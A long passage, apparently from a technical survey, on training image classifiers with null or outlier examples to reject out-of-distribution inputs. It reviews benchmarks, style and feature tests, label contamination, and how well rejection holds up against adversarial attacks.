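Methods that don't use null examples keep improving. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) train a second network to reproduce how a first one ranks and scores all the classes. This roughly halved FPR95 on CIFAR-10 for both near and far outliers. They note that even the best detectors on OpenOOD wrongly flag about 30% of known images.

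### What each source costs

Training with either kind of null example need not lower accuracy much on the known classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on the three datasets, and VOS lowered it by 0.1 to 0.8. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with outliers from the start, instead of fine-tuning with them later, reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.2% to 4.3% and lowered FPR95 further, to 6.2%.

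The loss of accuracy can be larger for known objects in unusual conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that Outlier Exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift.

Training with real outliers takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues' Outlier Exposure took 14 seconds per pass over the data, or under two and a half minutes for all ten passes. *OpenOOD v1.5* omits VOS and NPOS, which generate synthetic outliers, from its full ImageNet tests because they required too much computation.

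Most of the work in using real outliers is choosing them. To build its CIFAR outlier set, *OpenOOD v1.5* started with 800 ImageNet classes and removed 203 related to the known classes. It provides no outlier set for full ImageNet because images that do not overlap with the test sets were hard to collect. This overlap is mainly a problem for benchmarks, since someone deploying a classifier has no test set to keep separate and only needs to exclude the known classes from the outliers.

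When no suitable collection of real outliers exists, as may happen with an unusual kind of image, a designer has to make null examples from the known data. Random photographs are plentiful, but Liznerski and colleagues found that adding more made little difference when the known class was a texture. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that, for near OOD images, even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions between the known classes.

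Object detection in street scenes is a partial case, because the outliers must appear in a scene alongside known objects. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trains a detector on 10,702 images, some of which contain generated objects of 90 unfamiliar kinds. Using a quarter of the generated objects gave most of the benefit and barely affected the detection of known objects. Twenty of the 90 kinds also occur in the test sets. The detector performed worse when tested on kinds left out of training, which the paper attributes to the reduced variety of the outliers rather than to the missing overlap.

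## Do null examples tighten class boundaries or only move them?

Whether null examples tighten class boundaries or only move them depends mainly on how varied the examples are. Null examples from a single generator mostly teach a network to reject that generator's output. Large, varied collections of real images also help a classifier reject kinds of input absent from training, though they help least with inputs that resemble the known classes.

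### A test with unseen null examples

If a boundary has only moved, the classifier rejects the kind of null example it trained on but accepts about as much of everything else as before. This happened in the one-dimensional example, where the classifier trained on null examples from one side of the data and still accepted inputs on the other side.

One can test whether null examples tighten class boundaries by setting the threshold so that the classifier accepts a fixed share of real inputs, say 95%, and then measuring how many null inputs it accepts from families it never trained on. The share has to be fixed because raising the threshold can make any classifier reject more inputs of every kind.

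The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of inputs that four digit classifiers accept. Three of the classifiers trained with null examples, either noise alone or noise plus other kinds.

| Inputs | No null training | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits (fixed by the threshold) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Digits in faint pencil | 90 | 89 | 88 | 45 |
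| Noise (used in training) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters (not used) | 50 | 49 | 12 | 12 |
| Scrambled digits (not used) | 40 | 41 | 8 | 8 |

Reader A only moved its boundary, while reader B tightened it. Reader C matches B on ordinary digits and null inputs, but it rejects more than half of the digits written in faint pencil. The threshold was set on ordinary digits, so it does not prevent these rejections.

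A stricter test searches for inputs that the classifier accepts instead of sampling them from a predefined family. CEDA failed this test even on inputs close to the noise used in its training.

### Retraining on images that fooled the network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran a search of this kind, trained on the images it found, and searched again. They used a small MNIST digit classifier and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their search altered images at random and kept the highest-confidence image so far for each class. A small network drew each image by computing every pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

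The evolved images were mostly unrecognisable, but the digit classifier's median confidence in them was 99.99%. AlexNet's median confidence was 88.1%, about the same as its median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues added evolved fooling images to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network, and then evolved new images to fool it. For MNIST, they built 15 networks in succession this way, adding 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 in each later round. By the end, these images made up about a quarter of the training set.

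It did not help. Median confidence in the newly evolved images dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it was above 97% for all the others, including 99.15% for the last.

The networks had learned to reject the fooling images they were given. The published error rates imply that the 15th network misclassified only about two of the 2,300 fooling images held out from earlier rounds. Its error on real digits was 0.95%, against 0.94% for the first network. Retraining had moved the boundary around the old images, but the same generator could still produce new ones that fooled the network.

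Testing a retrained network only on old fooling images would also be misleading because a replacement network can seem partly immune to them without any null training. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ordinary MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When they evolved images against one network, the other gave the same label to only 46% of them on average.

The ImageNet result looks much better. After one round of retraining, median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. The retraining used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and it did not prevent fooling without that imbalance.

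To find out what the retrained network had learned, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 70 pictures from PicBreeder, a website where people evolve images by choosing the ones they like. These pictures come from the same type of generator as the fooling images, but people can recognise what they show. The network labelled 45 of them (64%) as fooling images, although it had not been trained on any like them. It had learned to detect the generator's style. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this style is easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why retraining failed on MNIST.

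They also made fooling images in two other ways, by evolving each pixel separately and by following the network's gradient, but they did not report trying either method against the retrained network. The fall to 11.7% therefore applies only to the kind of fooling image used in retraining.

### Unseen classes and unseen attacks

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, made the missing comparison with real photographs. They trained classifiers with some ImageNet classes as known and others as null. They then tested them on new images of the null classes and on images of classes absent from training. There were three versions:

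- **Dogs:** the known classes were dogs, the null classes were other four-legged animals, and the unseen classes included devices, vehicles and food.
- **Hunting dogs:** the known and null classes were different hunting dogs, and the unseen classes were other four-legged animals.
- **Mixed:** all three sets came from the same broad groups of categories.

The table gives AUROC when the highest softmax score among the known classes ranks the images.

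| Version | OOD test images | No null training | Reject class | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Trained null classes | 78.1 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Dogs | Unseen classes | 88.1 | 88.8 | 96.6 |
| Hunting dogs | Trained null classes | 70.2 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Hunting dogs | Unseen classes | 77.3 | 76.2 | 81.8 |
| Mixed | Trained null classes | 73.6 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Mixed | Unseen classes | 80.1 | 81.0 | 83.4 |

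With a reject class, almost none of the improvement carried over to unseen classes. With the uniform target, the gain on unseen classes was about 20% to 40% of the gain on trained classes, and this percentage was highest when the unseen classes were least like dogs.

Bisgin and colleagues prefer to fix the rate at which null images are accepted and measure the share of known images that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly. In the hunting-dog version, when 10% of images from the null classes used in training were accepted, the uniform target raised this share from 33.9% to 60.6%. When 10% of images from unseen classes were accepted, the uniform target raised it only from 44.0% to 47.6%, and a reject class lowered it to 39.7%.

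Even the small gains on unseen classes may have little to do with the null examples, because scoring by the highest logit instead of softmax achieves about as much. With the logit score, the hunting-dog network trained without null examples reaches an AUROC of 85.2% on unseen classes, higher than either null-trained network reaches with either score. In the other two versions, null training raised AUROC by at most 1.3 points over the ordinary network with the logit score.

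*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, by Lee and Kang, found a similar pattern in detectors fitted to real OOD images, which lost most or all of their gain when the test images came from a new source.

*VX-One* (2026) gives an idea of how much a network security classifier can gain from having seen a family of traffic. The experiment left out each of nine families in turn. At a fixed threshold, the classifier declined to label 37.5% of the left-out records on average. Retraining with the left-out family's own training records as null examples raised this to 87.9%, and for computer worms the rate rose from 22.7% to 93.2%. Because the null examples came from the family under test, these figures correspond to the noise row of the invented table. They don't measure how often the classifier would reject a further, unseen type of attack.

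### Which null examples carry over?

The best evidence of real tightening comes from Outlier Exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues list 41 pairings of known classes with a source of OOD images, and training on real outliers reduced false alarms in all but one, the scene classifier tested on new kinds of scene. Some of the photographic test sets may share content with the training outliers, so noise and computer-drawn blobs are clearer examples of kinds of input not seen in training. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the false-alarm rate on blobs fell from 16.2% to 0.6%.

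Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network. Detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on noise and other images without realistic local detail. They gave no figures for either effect. In terms of the density ratio, the weighting increases $q$ near the known classes and reduces it elsewhere, so we should expect some loss on noise. Training on null examples close to the classes evidently does not fully prepare a network to reject distant inputs.

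Training on varied outliers can also leave gaps in the rejection region far from the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a CIFAR-10 network with other ImageNet classes as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST digits, although these look nothing like the known classes to a person.

Another experiment in that paper suggests a reason. It reduced a network's features to the 32 main directions of variation in ImageNet photographs and one OOD set combined. This made that OOD set easier to detect but textures and wildlife photographs harder. Features that help detect one null family can thus work poorly for another.

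*RODEO* (2025) compares several sources of null examples for the same detector. These are its detection scores, in percent, on unaltered images:

| Null examples | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 | 60.1 | 59.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 | 90.0 | 61.8 |
| Mixtures with ImageNet photographs | 59.4 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Outliers generated to suit each dataset | 87.4 | 99.4 | 87.3 |

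Ordinary photographs worked well as null examples for small photographs and digits, but on head scans they were hardly better than noise. Generated outliers worked as well as photographs on CIFAR-10 and far better on the scans. Web photographs are presumably too different from head scans for the detector to learn from them where normal scans end.

Yao and colleagues make a small collection of outliers more varied by blending them with one another, choosing the mixing proportions so that the results differ from outliers the network already detects. In their two-dimensional illustration, blending outliers from only 10 clusters led the network to reject more of the plane. On photographs, they report relative reductions in FPR95 of 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100 compared with earlier advanced methods.

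### Measuring the regions themselves

Tests on chosen families of inputs check only a few points in the accepted region. Researchers have plotted entire regions for toy problems, such as Roos's three-pixel images, but photographs have too many dimensions for this. Projecting photographs onto a plane distorts the distances between them and can put quite different images at the same point.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundaries in the full input space instead. Starting from a CIFAR-10 test photograph, they looked for the smallest change that altered the network's label, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on, for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions.

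The boundary was close to the photograph in all 50 directions and usually between them. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with the number of directions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The training method affected the boundary much more than the architecture or the accuracy did.

Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training but did not test null training, so their results are only a baseline for it. The boundaries they measured separate one known class from another, such as deer from horses, so a nearby boundary is not necessarily a tight one. In a network with a rejection region, it would be useful to measure how far an input can change before it is rejected. That distance should be short for changes that destroy the object and much longer for changes that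 leave it recognisable.

Volume is another possible measure. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimates the size of a network's decision boundary from the volume of a thin layer around it. It makes this estimate for all possible inputs, for inputs near the training data, and for inputs near the boundaries between training classes.

The choice of inputs would matter just as much when measuring a rejection region. Nearly all possible images are static, so measuring total volume would make a network trained to reject noise seem to have shrunk its classes to almost nothing, even if its boundary near real photographs had not changed.

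### The cost of rejecting real inputs

A region can also be tight because it excludes real members of the class, as with reader C and Roos's best networks, which rejected readable digits. Outlier Exposure may have a similar problem, since it reduced accuracy on known objects in altered conditions. Holding acceptance at 95% on ordinary test images would hide both problems, so the test needs a separate set of real inputs in unusual styles.

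Null training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images when the null classes closely resemble the known ones. In Bisgin and colleagues' hunting-dog version, accuracy with nothing rejected was 68.3% without null examples, 65.6% with a reject class and 66.4% with the uniform target. They attribute part of the drop under the uniform target to weighting each null image as heavily as a known one.

Whether a tighter region is worthwhile depends on how common null inputs are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 inputs are null. If training lowers the share of null inputs accepted from 50% to 10%, it prevents 4 wrong acceptances. If it also lowers the share of real inputs accepted from 95% to 90%, it adds about 50 wrong rejections. The change is then worthwhile only if accepting a null input does more than 12 times as much harm as rejecting a real one.

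## Does the rejection region follow what an image shows?

A region can fit its class tightly and still have the wrong shape. If a digit classifier rejects every letter but also every 7 written in chalk, its region may depend on ink and paper rather than on whether the image shows a digit. Two tests can detect this problem.

The style test uses known objects in new styles and new objects in familiar styles. An animal classifier should accept a pencil sketch of a dog and reject a sharp photograph of a teapot. The feature test starts from a rejected image and changes it until the classifier accepts it. The accepted image should have gained a feature that people recognise as belonging to the predicted class, such as a cat's ears.

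The training loss guarantees neither result. If the training data contain no sketches and no null examples fall near the sketch or the teapot, both decisions depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Sketches of known objects, photographs of new ones

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a collection of photographs suited to the style test. The known classes are the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and the new objects come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes those classes. ImageNet's creators gathered both sets of photographs in the same way, so the two should differ in content but hardly in style.

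Yang and colleagues removed every class that is a broader or narrower term for a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the category tree is inconsistent for them, and removed classes that people confuse, such as viola and violin. This left 31,807 photographs in 637 classes.

Some cases have no right answer because the training images do not determine whether an input belongs to a new class. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, for example, may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then be either a new class or an unusual member of an existing one. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude such cases too.

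They used existing sets of corrupted photographs, sketches, and renditions such as cartoons, embroidery and toys to represent known objects in new styles. They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The first three columns below give the probability that a known object in a new style scores as more familiar than a photograph of a new object. The last column gives the same probability for ordinary photographs of known objects.

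| Score | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 |
| Highest logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 79.9 |
| ViM (features and logits combined) | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 64.8 |

All nine scores were below 50% on renditions and sketches, so they usually ranked a new object as more familiar than a rendition or sketch. To test whether this was only because renditions look less like the training photographs than new objects do, Yang and colleagues compared groups of images at similar visual distances from the training data. Energy and ViM still detected renditions more easily than new objects, while the softmax score showed no clear difference.

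The scores reject many images that the network classifies correctly, as well as sketches it would misread, which a classifier arguably should reject. When the energy threshold rejected 75% of the new objects, it also rejected 19% of the ordinary photographs, 67% of the corrupted ones and 61% of the renditions that the network had classified correctly. With the softmax score, these shares were 18%, 54% and 42%.

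The scores respond to style even in untrained networks. Yang and colleagues applied seven of them to networks with random weights, for which no image is more familiar than any other. The scores still tended to rate blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while they were near chance at detecting photographs of new objects.

None of the nine methods trains on null examples. They are all applied to networks that have finished ordinary training, so the results provide a baseline for null training but don't test it.

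### When the "new" objects are not new

The style test also needs correct labels, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that many supposedly OOD test images show known objects. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet, leaving out unclear cases:

| OOD test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
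| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a known class under another name. For example, Places has a "hayfield" category, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In others, the known object is incidental, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

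A perfect detector that accepts 95% of known images would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places, because some Places images contain known objects. This contamination raises the FPR95 of better detectors more, because they recognise more of those objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, one network's FPR95 fell by about 20 percentage points with the softmax score and 26 with the Mahalanobis distance.

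The replacement dataset, NINCO, contains 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. The best detector tested on it combined the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer (a newer kind of image network) pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals (often as sea lions), 84% of the doughnuts (often as bagels) and 73% of the chicken quesadillas (often as burritos).

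The fur seal pictures contain enough information to avoid this mistake. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, recognised 92% of them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject. With another pretrained network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the softmax score accepted none. Plain images would be easy to add as null examples, but none of the methods in this comparison trained on any.

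*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as benchmarks for ImageNet classifiers. The two have complementary weaknesses. More than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection of wildlife pictures, and Yang and colleagues warn that a change of source can introduce a hidden change of style. ImageNet-OOD mostly avoids this problem, but its final check for mislabelled images took six hours, which is less than a second per image if one person looked at every image. Some images may therefore still contain incidental objects from known classes.

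### Which question does the classifier answer?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a better score cannot fix these failures. A softmax score measures how unsure the network is about which known class to choose, and a feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal response is, but neither measures the probability that the input comes from another source.

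In one of the paper's examples, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

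The paper also measured how well a linear classifier could separate ImageNet images from OOD images using their features. It trained the classifier on both kinds of image, which a real detector could not do. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

Null training can change the features, so that limit does not apply to it. It also comes closer to measuring whether an input is OOD, because by the density-ratio formula an ideal reject score is the probability that the input came from the null examples rather than the real data. The paper accepts that an extra class for "anything else" is the most natural fix, but only if its training examples represent the OOD inputs the classifier will meet in use. The disagreement is therefore about whether any set of null examples can represent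 those inputs, and the evidence on unseen classes suggests that most do so only partly.

The paper's Outlier Exposure experiment comes closest here to testing how a null-trained network handles changes in style. In it, a CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy under covariate shift, tested with corrupted photographs and photographs from other collections.

Many of the pictures in one of those collections, CINIC-10, come from ImageNet, as do the outliers, so the network may have learned to be unsure about ImageNet pictures in general. But the experiment measured whether the network chose the right label, not whether it would have accepted the image. A full style test would also compare the network's confidence on restyled known objects with its confidence on new objects.

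### Raising confidence on a rejected image

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, present a method called RATIO that comes closer to passing the feature test. RATIO trains on the worst image in a small neighbourhood of every training image, whether real or null:

$$L_{\text{RATIO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{known}}\Big[\max_{\|u-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i} -\log S_y(u)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{null}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_2\le\epsilon_o} -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\log S_c(u)\Big]$$

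The first term is adversarial training, and the second is close to ACET's penalty on null examples. For small photographs, $\epsilon_i$ was 0.25 or 0.5 and $\epsilon_o$ was 1. A distance of 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by only 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

RATIO's null examples were real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, so its results are evidence for worst-case training but do not show that synthetic null examples would work as well.

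The table gives AUROC averaged over six OOD sets. For the worst case, Augustin and colleagues searched for the highest-confidence version of each OOD image within a distance of 1 of the original. RATIO and adversarial training both use an $\epsilon_i$ of 0.25 here.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 worst case | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 worst case |
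|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 94.2 | 1.6 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 0.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4 | 96.5 | 8.7 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 14.6 |
| Adversarial training, no null examples | 94.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 24.8 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 94.7 | 81.9 | – | – | – |
| RATIO | 93.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 | 74.4 | 86.9 | 54.5 |

Outlier Exposure has the best AUROC on unaltered images, but its detection fails almost completely when the OOD images are changed slightly. RATIO detects the changed images far better but loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. ACET has no CIFAR-100 results because its training failed on that dataset, while RATIO trained stably.

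The null term also helped on known images. On CIFAR-10, RATIO classified 70.5% of test images correctly under attacks of size 0.5, compared with 65.0% for adversarial training alone. With house numbers as the known classes, RATIO's worst-case AUROC was 97.5%, compared with 18.2% for Outlier Exposure. Augustin and colleagues think this task is easier because ordinary photographs look so different from house numbers.

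The CIFAR-100 average of 54.5% hides large differences:

| OOD images | Ordinary training, unaltered | RATIO, unaltered | RATIO, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 73.2 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Smoothed noise | 85.9 | 91.1 | 67.5 |
| Classroom photographs | 83.1 | 91.7 | 59.2 |
| House numbers | 86.8 | 84.5 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 83.9 | 81.0 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 28.9 |

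Without the two kinds of noise, the worst-case average is 40.5%. On the last three sets, RATIO also did worse than ordinary training on unaltered images. The null term added little to worst-case performance on the sets most like CIFAR-100. Adversarial training with an $\epsilon_i$ of 0.5 and no null examples reached 31.3% on the ImageNet photographs and 27.3% on CIFAR-10.

However, a low worst-case AUROC does not always mean that the rejection region fails to follow what an image shows. Augustin and colleagues found that features of a class can already emerge at a distance of 1, and a network should become more confident when they do. The feature test therefore requires looking at the images.

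Augustin and colleagues altered OOD images to raise the network's confidence in the class it already predicted. With ordinary training or Outlier Exposure, confidence rose but no visible features of the class appeared. With adversarial training, features appeared on CIFAR-10, but the network was often confident before they were clear. With ACET and RATIO, confidence started low and usually rose as the features emerged.

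Among networks trained on house numbers, only those using ACET and RATIO produced clearly visible digits. One CIFAR-100 network trained with RATIO turned a painting into three bottles. Altering known images instead produced pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and trucks, and antlers for deer.

Outlier Exposure and RATIO used the same null photographs, so the photographs alone cannot explain the difference. The worst-case search seems to be essential, but the null term also matters, because adversarial training without it made networks confident too early.

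RATIO sometimes fails the feature test too. In some examples, its confidence rose to 100% without any recognisable feature appearing, and its confidence was sometimes already high on the original OOD image. Augustin and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not count how often people could recognise the predicted class, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### One generative model per digit

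A classifier can also get meaningful errors without null examples. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate variational autoencoder on each of the ten digits. To classify an image, their model searches for the best imitation of it that each autoencoder can produce. It tries 8,000 random codes per digit, then improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The fit $\ell_c$ for digit $c$ falls as the squared distance between the image and the imitation grows, and as the code becomes more unusual.

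The model turns the ten fits into scores:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta}{\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(e^{\alpha \ell_k(x)} + \eta\big)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale and $\eta$ is a small constant. If no digit fits, $\eta$ dominates every term and each score is near 10%. Suppose only "7" fits, with a score of 90%. Its exponential is then 80 times $\eta$. If the fit worsens until the exponential equals $\eta$, the score falls to 2/11, or 18%.

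This formula has the same form as the ideal scores under a uniform target when the density of null examples is constant, so the model gets the effect of null examples spread evenly over the input space without sampling any. But the constant alone is not enough. When Schott and colleagues used this softmax in ordinary convolutional networks, they saw no improvement on unrecognisable images.

The generative model classified 99.0% of test digits correctly. The smallest error-causing change found by any attack had a median size of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network and 1.4 for an adversarially trained one. The changes that caused errors in the adversarially trained network were clearly visible but made little sense to people, while many of the digits altered to cause errors in the generative model looked like something between the original digit and the predicted one.

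The generative model from Schott and colleagues has a separate autoencoder for each digit, so its rejection region probably follows what an image shows. The score for "7" rises only when the image moves closer to something the "7" autoencoder can generate, or farther from what the other autoencoders can generate. Schott and colleagues also started from noise and altered it to try to raise confidence in "1" above 90%. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but the generative model did not.

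The same design could do badly on the style test, although Schott and colleagues did not run that test. A 7 with its black and white pixels swapped is 28 away from the original, far more than the 2.3 that is typically enough to cause an error. Unless the autoencoder has learned to draw such digits, the model should fit the swapped image poorly and give it low confidence, even though anyone can read it. The model measures similarity in pixels, which is a reasonable stand-in for meaning when all the digits share one style.

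It is also hard to extend. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the model reached only 54% accuracy, and the search takes longer with every added class.

### Null examples that show a known class

Null training can follow what an image shows only if the images labeled null do not show known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues counted mislabeled images among real photographs that other researchers had chosen as OOD, often after checking. Their counts do not measure how often generated images are mislabeled, but a generator that starts from a known class can produce an image that still shows it. For example, a Dream-OOD sample that lies too close to its class may produce a picture of that class.

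Suppose 20% of the null examples show known classes, in the same proportions and styles as the real data, and real and null examples have equal weight. By the density-ratio formula, the ideal reject score on a real image is then at least $0.2/1.2$, or 17%, which lowers confidence but doesn't necessarily cause rejection.

If instead all of that 20% shows one of ten equally common classes, null examples outnumber real ones two to one among images of that class. The ideal reject score for those images is 67%, so the classifier rejects the whole class. With 100 equally common classes, contamination of just over 1%, if concentrated in one class, pushes that class's reject score above 50%.

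RATIO may have had this problem with real outliers. On CIFAR-100, when it failed to produce sensible features, the class was usually "girl", "woman", "boy" or "man". Augustin and colleagues suspect that one cause is the large number of people in 80 Million Tiny Images, because training pushed the network towards uncertainty around those pictures. Another cause may be that people are hard to draw and viewers easily notice faults in them.

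Contaminated test sets can hide the damage. If the null training examples and the OOD test images both contain hay, a network that has learned to reject hay will score higher for doing so.

Filtering null examples by class name removes only some of those that show known objects. Five of the test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected took their classes from ImageNet-21K and excluded the known class names, yet between 20% and 53% of their images showed known objects. Methods that generate null examples can instead discard those too close to a known class in feature space, as Koch and colleagues did with blends.

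Letting the classifier itself filter the images is riskier. If a filter discarded every null example that NINCO's best detector accepted, it would remove 98% of the fur seals, even though the discarded images are correct null examples and the most useful ones for training the network.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a clean and difficult OOD test set must be checked by hand, because an automatic filter would have to solve the detection problem that the set is meant to test. Checking by hand quickly becomes impractical for training sets. At five seconds per image, checking the million images that Sun and Liu's method generates for 100 classes would take about 1,400 hours. Checking a random sample of 400 would take about half an hour and would estimate the overall contamination rate to within about 5 percentage points. But with 100 classes, a sample that small could easily miss the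 concentrated contamination that does the most harm, so sampling more heavily from the null examples generated near each class would be better.

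## Does rejection hold against an attacker?

An attacker who knows that a classifier can reject inputs will look for images that it accepts. An adaptive attack does this by searching against the defended model, including its reject class or threshold. Researchers have more often tested reject classes with attack images made for another model, or with standard attacks that ignore rejection. Defences look strong in these tests, but the ones that outsiders later attacked directly gave almost no protection.

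### Attack images made on another model

Suppose an image of a 7 starts at 0 on a line that measures how much it has been changed, and an undefended classifier switches from "7" to "1" at 5. An attack on that classifier stops just past the boundary, at 5.1. A defended classifier that rejects everything between 4.8 and 5.5 will always reject the altered image. But an attacker who targets the defended classifier can continue to 5.6 and always succeed, with about 10% more change to the image.

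In a transferred attack, the attacker makes the images on one model and uses them on another. Roos used only transferred attacks, so his results show how the defended networks classify those images, but not how hard it is to find others that the networks accept.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish between attackers who don't know the defence exists, attackers who know how it works and can train a copy, and attackers who have the defended model's parameters. They argue that any defence should easily stop the first kind, so stopping them is weak evidence that it is secure.

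Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, aimed specifically at transferred attacks. They added a NULL class and trained the network to choose it with a probability that depends on how much an image has changed:

1. Train the network briefly on clean images.
2. Attack it on held-out images, changing one pixel at a time, and record what fraction of the images it misclassifies by the time a given number of pixels has changed. This fraction becomes the NULL probability for that amount of change.
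3. Continue training on a mixture of clean and altered images, giving the altered ones their NULL probability and dividing the rest among the real classes.

If an altered 7 has a NULL probability of 50%, for example, its target is 50% NULL, 45% "7" and 5% shared among the other nine digits. Hosseini and colleagues graded the labels because clean test images also differ slightly from the training images, and a network that rejected images for any small difference would reject many clean ones.

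The attacker had only 150 labelled digits or 250 labelled traffic signs from which to build a substitute network. Attacks aimed at a chosen class succeeded against an ordinary digit network 66% of the time when they could change 10% of the pixels, and 78% of the time when they could change 20%. None succeeded against the NULL-trained network. On traffic signs, almost no attacks succeeded when they altered a few pixels, and fewer than 10% succeeded when they could change every pixel slightly. The successful attacks made moderate changes, large enough to affect the label but too small to trigger NULL reliably.

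With the defence, accuracy rose slightly on digits, from 99.35% to 99.46%, and fell slightly on signs, from 97.77% to 97.37%. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a uniform target, which improved robustness but gave a worse balance between accuracy and detection.

Some attackers could query the defended network. This helped them little, because the network classified most of their queries as NULL, so they learned little about its decision boundaries. But no attacker had the network's parameters or more than a few hundred labelled images, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attack.

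### Using attack images as null examples

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) went further and attacked the defended network itself. They trained an ordinary network, made attack images against it, and trained a new network with those images as an outlier class, which made up one third of each training batch.

The tests used two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a small number of influential pixels. JSMA took the defence into account because it targeted the strongest wrong class other than the outlier class. The digit network detected at least 99.7% of the fast gradient images and 84% of the JSMA images.

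Networks trained with an outlier class did not always reject images from an attack they hadn't trained on. A network trained on JSMA images also detected most fast gradient images, but one trained on fast gradient images detected only 9.6% of JSMA images and misclassified the other 90.4%. As with the evolved fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, the network had learned to reject images made by one method.

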